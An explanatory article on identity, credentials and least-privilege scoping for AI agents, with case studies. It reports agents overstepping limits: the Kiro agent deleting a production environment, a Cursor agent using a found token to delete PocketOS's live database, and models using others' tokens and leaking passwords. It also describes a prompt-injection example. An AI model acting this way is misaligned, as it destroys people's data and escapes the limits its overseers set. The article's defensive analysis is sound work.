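# Non-human identities and bounded scope for AI agents

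## What identity and permission mean for software that chooses its own actions

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what in a computer system. It was developed for people, who log in, and for programs, which run under accounts that people set up for them. AI agents are a newer case. In an agent, an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a command to a cloud service, with limited human supervision. An agent that works inside a company needs access to the company's systems, so someone has to decide which account it uses, what that account may do, and how to tell the agent's actions later from those of the person who started it.

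Suppose a company runs a scheduled query each month that reads the usage records in its cloud account, adds up the costs by department and writes a billing report. In March the totals are wrong, and a finance analyst asks an AI agent to find and fix the fault. The agent must read the usage records, read and edit the query, and run it again. It does not need to delete the records, open the payroll files in the same account or create new users, although the analyst's own login may allow some of this.

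### Accounts, roles, scopes and tokens

When the agent asks for the usage records, the cloud service takes three steps. Identification establishes which identity the agent claims, usually by a name or number. Authentication tests that claim, for instance against a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that identity may perform this operation on this resource. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and they call it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If the agent works under the analyst's login, the analyst is the principal for everything the agent does, and the logs will attribute those actions to the analyst.

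An account is a system's record of one identity, together with the means of proving it and the permissions attached to it. People have user accounts, while programs often have service accounts, which administrators create for software. Several programs may share one service account for years. The wider term "non-human identity" covers any account or credential that software, rather than a person, holds.

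Companies usually grant permissions through roles, which are named bundles of permissions given to everyone who does a particular job. A "billing administrator" role might allow its holder to read usage records and edit queries, but also to change the payment method and close the account. A scope, by contrast, is the explicit set of operations, resources and conditions granted to one agent. For the March repair, the scope could allow the agent to read one specific folder, edit and run one specific query, and write to one specific file, and require it to stop at six that evening.

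An agent's effective authority is what it can do once all grants, limits and prohibitions combine. Neither its role nor its scope determines this. Saltzer and Schroeder show why it is hard to work out with the example of a user named O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has permission to read it, can change the list of permitted readers, can change who controls that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot delete usage records but can edit its own role can give itself that permission and then delete them.

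Software usually presents a token with each request rather than a password. A token is a digital pass that commonly states whom it concerns, what it allows and when it expires. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An API key is a cruder credential, a long string that lets one program call another program's interface (its API). *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the weaknesses of both. An API key does not prove who is calling, and it tends to open the whole service. A bearer token can carry some limits, but anyone who steals it can use it. Agents make theft more likely because they carry these credentials across many tools, and people leave copies in configuration files and logs. A sender-constrained token reduces the danger because it works only with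 a secret key that its rightful user holds.

OAuth is the most common standard for issuing such tokens. It lets a person give a program limited access without giving it a password, and it involves four parties:

- The user, whom the standard calls the resource owner, has access to something and can pass part of that access on. Here this is the analyst.
- The client is the software that wants access: the application in which the agent runs.
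- The authorization server authenticates the user and issues tokens. In a company this is usually the central login service.
- The resource server holds what the client wants, here the usage records and the query.

In the usual sequence, the client sends the analyst's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants. The analyst logs in there and approves the list, and the authorization server returns a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends to the resource server with each request. The resource server checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the operation. The agent never sees the analyst's password. However, the approval assumes that the analyst has some idea of what the client will do with the access, which is easier to predict for an application that prints photographs than for an agent.

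### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and two of them matter most for agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes investigation easier. If the March usage records vanish and only two identities had permission to delete them, an investigator has only those two to examine.

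Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, the system must reliably identify the source of every request. Designers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. If the analyst withdraws the agent's access at noon, a system still relying on its nine o'clock check will let the agent carry on.

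A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a rule that grants access tends to block someone legitimate, who complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access lets someone through, perhaps unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

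*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a system can check every request and still go wrong, using what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing information.

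Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A "confused deputy" is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The obvious patches fail because refusing all files in the compiler's directory would block legitimate uses, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added one. Tymshare changed the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

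Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and proves the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a customer without a ticket for the billing file would have none to give. Hardy worked for a company that sold an operating system built on capabilities, so he was not neutral about the solution, but his account of the problem holds without it.

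An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, but it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, someone places instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as a web page, an email or a database field. The model may then act on those instructions as though its user had given them. In the billing case, the description field in a usage record might contain an instruction to copy the customer list to an outside address. The agent might have access to that list even though the person who wrote the instruction does not.

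*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, takes up Hardy's term and recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query, and programmers can stop it properly by sending the command and the data separately. A language model does not separate the two. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark which passages are data, but in the NCSC's view these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. The Record, a security news outlet, quotes the agency's conclusion that prompt injection will remain "a residual risk" which organisations must manage through design and operation. If that is right, permissions that the model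 cannot alter have to limit what a misled agent can do.

### Neither a user nor an ordinary program

Employers give people fairly wide roles and mostly get away with it. The analyst may be able to delete the usage records but knows what they are for, and would have to answer for deleting them. A conventional program has no judgment and needs none. The monthly query performs the same steps each time, so an engineer can read its code, list the operations and permit exactly those. (Many engineers permit a good deal more, to save time.)

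The agent chooses its steps at run time from the text it reads, including the analyst's request, the query's code, error messages and the records themselves. It may correct a single line on one run, and delete the records and try to rebuild them on another. NIST warns that agents working from broad instructions can try many ways to reach a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and destroy whole datasets in the process. Even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. So nobody can list the agent's operations in advance, as they could the query's, or hold it to account, as they could the analyst. An agent may be better than the analyst at finding the faulty line, but someone else still has to answer for what it does, and an attacker whose text reaches it can use the same skill for other purposes.

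*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares human and agent identity in more detail. A person has a body that persists, features such as fingerprints that allow later checks, and legal standing. An agent has none of these, and its operators can copy it, reconfigure it or run it with no memory of earlier sessions. The paper also separates four possible meanings of "the agent's identity" that people easily confuse.

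| Level | What it identifies | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model | The model behind many companies' agents |
| Agent | One configuration of instructions, tools and credentials | The finance department's billing assistant |
| Workload | One running process | The copy that started on one server at 10:15 |
| Delegated | Authority that a person or organisation has passed on | The analyst's approval to edit one query |

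Proof at one level does not establish the others. For example, a valid workload credential shows that a trusted process is making the request, but the receiving system can't use it to predict what the process will do next. Otsuka and colleagues conclude from differences like these that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. Fisher and Galluzzo take the opposite view, that agent protocols will build on existing standards.

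The case for designing agent identity from scratch seems overstated, at least for authentication. A correct password doesn't show what a person will do next either, and systems have authenticated ordinary programs for decades, even though those programs have no bodies or legal standing. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate authentication as the most mature part of the field, and find the worst gaps where authority passes from one agent to another through several steps. The new features of agents mainly affect how much they should be allowed to do and who is accountable for the result. On accountability, NIST says an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

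### The question before NIST

The institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security practice from commercial products, took up the problem in February 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to identify agents so that access systems "can distinguish between agent and human identities" and then manage actions ranging from those a person approves to those an agent takes alone. The project would also cover authorization, the link between an agent and the user it acts for, logging, and the origin of the data and prompts an agent receives.

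Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. Should an agent's identity last for one task or stay fixed? How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? How can anyone establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed"? Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, the analyst may be entitled to see department costs and a staff list, but an answer that joins them could reveal one person's salary. Other questions concern tamper-proof logs, proof that a human authorised an action, and ways to contain the harm after a successful prompt injection.

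The project would cover only agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds might include public-facing agents or those of private individuals. The proposed use cases are office work, security operations and software development. The scope includes the billing agent but not chat models that rely on their training data alone or systems that only look up documents before answering. The standards under consideration include OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, which relies on OAuth for authorization.

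Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. The programme entry for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page uses "SI" where the concept paper used "AI" because a September executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence". The change keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It intends to publish a practice guide with example implementations from its laboratories. For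 now, a company with an agent already working on its billing data has to assemble its own arrangement from existing standards.

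## Choosing whose identity an agent runs under

Before the billing agent can read usage records, the company has to choose which identity the agent will run under. It could let the agent use the analyst's account, put it on a service account that other programs already share, issue a workload identity to the software that runs it, or create an identity for this agent alone. The choice determines which permissions the agent starts with and which name appears in the log.

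| Identity | What the agent can do at the start | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own account | Everything the analyst can do, including opening payroll files | The analyst |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account has needed | The account, whichever program acted |
| A workload identity | Whatever the role for that software allows | The software, and often the running copy |
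| A dedicated agent identity | Only what someone grants to this agent | The billing agent |

### Four identities for one agent

Running the agent under the analyst's account takes no setup, because the analyst has already logged in. Coding agents often run on the developer's computer and use the credentials they find there. In April 2026 guidance, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that developers often give these agents their own administrator login. Some choose a role for production, the live systems that customers use.

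The one good reason to lend an agent a person's account is that the agent then cannot show that person anything they are not allowed to see. An assistant with wide access of its own could become a confused deputy and reveal salaries to anyone in finance who asks. Delegation offers the same protection and keeps the agent identifiable, but not every system supports it. Where it is unavailable, using the person's account is defensible for work on test data, or for a short job in which the person has few permissions and watches every step.

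AWS has a partial remedy for the confusion in the log. Some agents reach Amazon's services through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that passes a model's requests on to tools. If Amazon runs the server, the server marks each request, and AWS shows how a company can use the mark to let a developer delete files but block the developer's agent from deleting them. The log still records the developer's role as the identity, with the server's name beside it. But many coding agents can also run commands on the command line, and requests made that way carry no mark, so the log shows only the developer.

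A shared service account takes nearly as little effort to set up, since it already exists. The monthly billing query may run under one, along with a backup program and a few reports. The agent would inherit the permissions of all of them. If the usage records vanished, an investigator would find the account's name but have to work out which program had used it. Shutting the agent out would mean changing the account's password, which would also stop the backups. This option is hard to defend for an agent that can change anything. It might be acceptable for a brief trial on data that every program on the account may read, or for an old system that accepts only one software login, if something in front of that system records which agent sent each request.

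With a workload identity, the platform running the software checks what the software is and where it is running, then issues it credentials, so nobody has to copy a password into a file. On Amazon's hosting service for agents, for example, an administrator chooses a role when setting up the agent, and the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The company needs a platform that can make these checks, which is easier to arrange on its own servers than on an analyst's laptop. A workload identity also identifies a piece of software rather than a job. If one finance application runs both a billing agent and a payroll agent under the same role, both agents can open the payroll files, and the log may not distinguish between them. Workload identities suit applications that run a single agent, or several with the same needs.

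A dedicated identity starts with no permissions, so somebody has to decide what to grant, and that decision accounts for much of the extra work. The technical change can be small. In one of AWS's examples, a developer edits a line in a settings file so that the agent uses a role called "agent-dev-role". AWS recommends giving such roles narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles and adding a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do even if someone later configures it badly. An administrator who copies the analyst's permissions to the agent gets a clearer log and can switch the agent off without locking the analyst out, but the agent can still do as much damage as before.

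A dedicated identity should be the normal choice for an agent that runs unattended or can alter live data. It works less well for agents that exist for only a few minutes, because the company's directory would soon fill with entries for agents that no longer exist. For these, a workload identity issued for each run makes more sense. A workload identity can also serve as an agent's dedicated identity if the workload runs only that agent, such as a billing agent.

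### What companies do now

*The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives some idea of how companies choose. It reports the results of an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association for the security industry, which received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. Aembit stands to gain if companies believe that they manage agents' identities badly. The percentages are rough indications at best. Baron does not explain how CSA found the respondents, and 18% of them reported using no agents, so some answers may describe expectations rather than practice.

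When asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% did not know. Respondents could give more than one answer, and evidently many organisations mix approaches.

Baron puts these figures under the heading "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities", but they count organisations rather than agents, so they cannot show that most agents lack distinct identities. A company with one agent on an employee's login and fifty on their own identities would appear in both groups. Baron's executive summary omits the 36% who use dedicated identities, and so does the press release that announced the survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI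 Agent from Human* (2026).

Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's own permissions typically determine what it can access. Another 25% said that predefined rules or automation logic do, 23% said the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% said a shared account. Some organisations that give agents their own identities may therefore not be using those identities to limit them, although the questions about identity and access differ too much for an exact comparison. About half (52%) said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

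Baron also reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need (53% "somewhat" and 21% strongly). This figure reflects professional opinion. CSA did not compare any agent's permissions with those its task required, so the figure doesn't measure how much excess access agents have.

The press release overstates the survey's headline finding when it says that 68% of organisations "can't clearly distinguish" between human and agent activity. In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could tell the two apart "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including those who could do it fairly well. Baron's detailed findings keep the word "very", but the executive summary omits it. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them. The result therefore does not mean that two thirds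 of companies are unable to tell agents from people, but it still matters because someone investigating an incident needs to be certain who acted.

### The Kiro disruption

An incident at Amazon shows what can happen when an agent runs under a person's role. In December 2025 a disruption hit Cost Explorer, the tool AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, which GeekWire places in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AI had caused it. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

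In a public reply, Amazon called the interruption "brief" and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had enquired about the disruption. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also denied that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event in question had happened elsewhere in the company.

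The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, the agent was working with an engineer's permissions. Amazon's published reply does not mention what Kiro did, so the report of the deletion relies on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

Amazon is right that the role mattered. AWS would have carried out the same commands from an engineer with the same role. But an engineer repairing a live service would normally look for a smaller fix before deleting the whole environment, and would probably ask a colleague first. Amazon has not published details of the fault that Kiro was meant to fix, so a person might also have rebuilt the environment, though it seems unlikely that they would have done so without warning anyone.

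At least three of the safeguards assumed a careful human, the first being the broad role. AWS wrote in its April guidance that developers' permissions are often broad because "human judgment serves as a safeguard", and that an agent that inherits them works without that judgment and at machine speed. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim two months earlier that the agent's autonomy was irrelevant.

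The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for the changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

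Finally, Kiro by default asks for permission before it acts. This only helps if someone considers the request. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", which suggests that they had either switched the requests off or approved them without much thought, though Amazon has not said which.

Having a person act on an agent's advice does not guarantee against mistakes either. Fortune (2026) reports on a separate incident in Amazon's retail business in which, by the company's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said, according to The Decoder, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but it doesn't address how large the mistakes are. AWS itself notes that an agent can make thousands of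 calls in seconds.

So the misconfigured role made the disruption possible, and the agent's choice of repair triggered it. It is not convincing to call one the cause and the other "a coincidence", Amazon's word in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

If Kiro had run under its own role, it would not have automatically inherited the engineer's extra permissions, including any granted by an unnoticed error. Amazon could have let Kiro edit the service's code without letting it delete the environment, and the log would have named Kiro. Someone could still have given Kiro's role too many permissions, but they would have had to make that mistake while considering what an agent should be allowed to do.

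### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. There are two first-hand accounts. Crane gives the founder's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab gives the explanation of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

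The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds, by Crane's account.

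Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume as the live database. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that had no reservation. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

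When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations after the event and they may be plausible but false. The deletion request and the misplaced token are better evidence, and the two accounts agree on both.

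Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to a single environment, though the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab is more convincing about which tokens Railway offered. But these limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no limits on what it may do there, apart from a separate OAuth arrangement for outside applications. A project token that could manage the live website's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

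Railway also designed its safeguards for human users. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API had no such delay, because Railway assumed that an engineer had written the program sending the request and intended the deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the website. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that API deletions would have the same delay.

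A person holding Crane's token could have deleted the database just as quickly, but few people who run into a login problem on a test system would search unrelated files for a credential and use it to delete storage. Claude Opus 4.6 had shown a similar tendency before. In February 2026 Anthropic reported tests in which the model was given computer-use tasks that the testers had made impossible. It frequently worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. The American Bazaar describes two more cases, in which the model used a GitHub token that was not its own and a Slack token it had found in its environment. However, Anthropic also found the model more cautious than its predecessor in coding scenarios that involved destructive actions, such as deleting data volumes. A company cannot predict from such tests whether its own agent will search for a password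 when it shouldn't.

If PocketOS had given the agent its own Railway identity, limited to staging, the agent could not have deleted the live database under that identity. But Crane's token would still have been in the file. Because it was a bearer token, Railway would have accepted it from the agent as readily as from Crane, and would have had no reason to connect the request with the agent's own identity. The staging limit would therefore not have applied to that request.

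To prevent the deletion, PocketOS would have had to keep the token where the agent could not read it, or limit the token's permissions so that it could not do harm. If the agent had run under its own account on the developer's computer, without permission to open the developer's files, it might never have found the token. But if the token was in the project folder that the agent needed for its work, a separate account would have made no difference.

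The problem persists. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November in which a coding agent could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The agent read all the variables on the user's computer and leaked live passwords.

### Why people still lend agents their logins

NIST's August 2026 post treats lending credentials to agents and running agents under local accounts as old mistakes that agents have revived. Security staff have long told people not to share passwords, yet giving an agent one's personal or company credentials has quickly become common. Fisher and Galluzzo write that "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts", because it prevents an organisation from establishing who carried out a transaction and whether they had permission.

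Their main concern is non-repudiation, evidence strong enough that the person who did something cannot credibly deny it. Banks need it for payments, and hospitals need it for sharing health records. If an agent can approve payments under the analyst's login, the analyst can blame the agent for a payment they approved themselves, and the company may have no way to show otherwise. Worse for the analyst, they may have to answer for a payment the agent made.

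The warning about local accounts is about agents that people install on their own computers to write software or prepare documents. Such an agent can impersonate the user and has all of the user's access. The organisation also struggles to keep a central list of its agents. NIST still expects people to keep using local agents, and suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can run code without reaching everything else.

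Both practices persist because they are convenient. Managers want a return on their spending on AI, and a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial working. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. Many developers also prefer to work on their own machines. Giving an agent a proper identity takes longer. In the CSA survey, 17% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days and 7% said more than ten. The remaining third did not know. Baron does not break these figures down by type of identity, but even a few days is a long time for an analyst who needs one query fixed that week.

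Requiring a user to approve each step does not make it safe for an agent to use that user's login. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this likely result to an attack in which criminals send so many login requests to someone's phone that the victim eventually accepts one. Some agents can also ask the user for information in the middle of a task, and an agent that gets a password this way can impersonate the user again. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to use this feature for sensitive information.

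NIST says that consumer services will have to make the secure option the easy one, or people will keep sharing credentials. The same probably holds inside companies. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Crane still ended up with the broadest one. A company that wants its staff to use separate identities for agents should have a narrow role ready before anyone asks for it, and agent software that selects this role by default. AWS cautions that a developer can still change the setting back to a personal role. Limiting the personal role's permissions would restrict the agent, but also the developer's own work.

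## Registering an agent and giving it its own credentials

If the company gives the billing agent its own identity, the agent needs a register entry, a named owner and a credential. Someone has to replace the credential regularly and close the identity when the work ends. The company probably already has other agents, so it should start by finding them.

### Finding the agents already running

Agents leave traces in several places. The central login service lists the applications that employees have approved through OAuth, and each cloud account lists its service accounts and API keys. *Manage AI agents*, a guide from Okta, which sells login services, begins with unauthorised OAuth approvals because these often let unregistered agents into important systems.

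Such records won't reveal an agent that works under a person's login, so the company has to look for those agents on employees' computers. Microsoft launched Agent 365, a service for managing agents, in May 2026. At launch, its tools could detect one local agent on Windows computers, OpenClaw, and Microsoft planned to add others such as Claude Code. A preview feature could also import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft planned to start showing in June which identities each local agent used and which cloud resources those identities could reach. That would let an administrator start with the agents that could do the most harm.

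A tool that searches for known products will probably miss an analyst's short script that calls a model directly, so the company also has to ask its staff what agents they use and tell them what it means by "agent". Baron reports that 63% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently. One department may think of its agent as ordinary automation and leave it off the list.

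### What the register should contain

Booth and colleagues asked the public which details are essential to an agent's identity. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply from a company that builds digital identity software, lists the owning organisation, the hardware and software the agent runs on, what it may do, and the chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. That is enough to trace an action, but a reviewer also needs to know what the agent is for and when its access should end. A workable entry for the billing agent might look like this:

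| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number that the company never reuses |
| Purpose | Find and correct faults in the monthly billing query |
| People responsible | A finance manager for the purpose, a data engineer for the setup |
| Configuration | Model, version of the instructions, list of tools |
| Location | The finance project in the company's cloud account |
| Users | The analysts for whom the agent may act |
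| Access | Read usage records, edit and run one query, write one report |
| Credentials | Type, issuer, expiry date and storage place, but never the secret itself |
| Dates | Created, last reviewed, due to end |

The configuration field goes out of date fastest because developers often change instructions and tools. Microsoft recommends keeping agents' configurations and permissions in the same version-controlled repository as code, where colleagues can review each change. The register can then copy the current version from there automatically.

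The simplest way to keep developers from ignoring a register is to issue credentials only to agents listed in it. Microsoft's login directory, Entra, works roughly this way for agents that developers create through its agent tools. But a developer can still create an ordinary application account and call it an agent. Microsoft warns that no one is assigned responsibility for such an account and that Entra does not manage it as an agent.

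### Naming a human owner

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between two roles. The owner handles its setup and credentials. The sponsor answers for its purpose and decides whether it should continue, but has no technical control over it. This division makes sense for the billing agent, since a data engineer can tell whether it works but not whether finance still needs it.

Microsoft requires each agent to have at least one sponsor but also advises searching every quarter for agents without one, so compliance evidently needs checking. If a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's system transfers the role to that person's manager. The register still shows a sponsor, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. A transfer should therefore prompt a review of whether anyone still needs the agent.

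In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents said the security team mainly decides how agents authenticate and gain access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Only 9% named the identity and access team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. Asked who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted, 28% said security or IT, 25% development or engineering, 18% the business or product owner, and 6% the user who had started the agent, while 15% did not know.

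The answers concern departments, so they don't show how many agents have a named person behind them. Baron also accepts that spreading responsibility is not in itself a sign of immaturity. A security team can set the rules for every agent while a finance manager is responsible for this one, but problems arise when each assumes the other is checking.

### Deciding what counts as one agent

Before issuing a credential, the company has to decide what the credential will identify. The billing agent uses a model that other agents also use. It has its own configuration of instructions and tools, may be installed in more than one place, and may run several times a day.

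| One identity for each | What the log can show |
|---|---|
| Model | Which model was involved, but not whether the billing agent or the payroll agent was using it |
| Configuration | That the billing agent acted, but not which copy or run |
| Deployment | Which installation acted, with a break in the history if someone reinstalls the agent |
| Run | Exactly which run acted, though someone must link the runs to see the agent's history |

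One identity per model is too broad to be useful. Microsoft recommends one per "logical agent", which roughly means one per configuration. Copies that share the load use the same identity, while agents with different responsibilities get separate ones. Google Cloud ties the identity to the deployment. If a developer deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new identity, and an administrator must grant its permissions again.

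For the billing agent, the best choice is to attach the identity to the configuration and add a run number to every log entry. Correcting a typo in the instructions technically changes the configuration, but the company should keep the same identity through such changes. It should also record each version, so that an investigator can tell which model and instructions were in use in March. If the agent is given a new job, such as approving refunds, it should get a new identity.

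For agents that exist for only a few minutes, a program can create a Microsoft identity at the start of a task and delete it at the end, although Microsoft limits some outside management platforms to 250 identities per template. SpruceID proposes a compromise in which the identity lasts but the permissions expire with the task or session. This also answers Booth and colleagues' question about whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, because the log keeps a continuous history while the agent has access only when it has work to do.

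In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity, and each agent gets its own when it is published. Sharing an identity is convenient during development, but if an agent deletes a test file, the identity in the log will not show which agent did it.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify software

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for workload identities. SPIRE, software that implements the standards, examines a running program from outside and issues it a short-lived identity document.

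SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", although no AI is involved.) For the billing agent, it would work as follows:

1. An administrator tells the server which properties identify the billing software, for example that it runs from a particular software package under a particular system account. The administrator also chooses its SPIFFE name, which combines the company's domain with a path such as "agents/billing".
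2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can present a statement about the machine that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the billing software starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside that machine. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is making the request and gathers facts about it, such as its system account and software package.
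5. The helper compares these facts with the administrator's description. If they match, it gives the software an identity document that the server has signed. Otherwise the software gets nothing.
6. The helper replaces the document before it expires, typically after about an hour.

The document can be a certificate, which comes with a secret key that the software uses to prove the certificate is its own. It can also be a signed token that carries the SPIFFE name. The token is easier to pass between systems, but it is only a bearer token. Services that receive either form check the server's signature and read the name.

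A valid document proves that software matching the administrator's description was running on a machine the server recognised. The strength of that proof depends on the description. If it specifies only the system account, any program running under that account can obtain the same identity. On a laptop where a coding agent and its developer share an account, SPIRE might not distinguish between them. An agent that can run its own commands may also start a second program that matches the description.

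Even a precise description covers only the software, or, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, "the container and not the content". If a hidden instruction in a usage record misleads the model, the billing software's files stay the same, so SPIRE will keep renewing the software's identity document. The model often runs on another company's servers, where SPIRE does not examine it.

### API keys, bearer tokens and DPoP

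Many services do not accept SPIFFE documents directly, so the billing software may have to exchange its document for an OAuth token, or use an API key if a service supports nothing better. These credentials differ mainly in what a thief would need in order to use them.

| Credential | What the service checks | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Whether the key is valid | The key |
| Bearer token | Whether the token is genuine, current and covers the request | The token, before it expires |
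| Sender-constrained token | The same, and whether the caller holds the matching secret key | The token and the use of that key |

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to make a sender-constrained token. The client signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key.

1. The client creates the two keys.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it includes a signed proof that contains the public key, the time, a unique number and the address to which it is sending the request.
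3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
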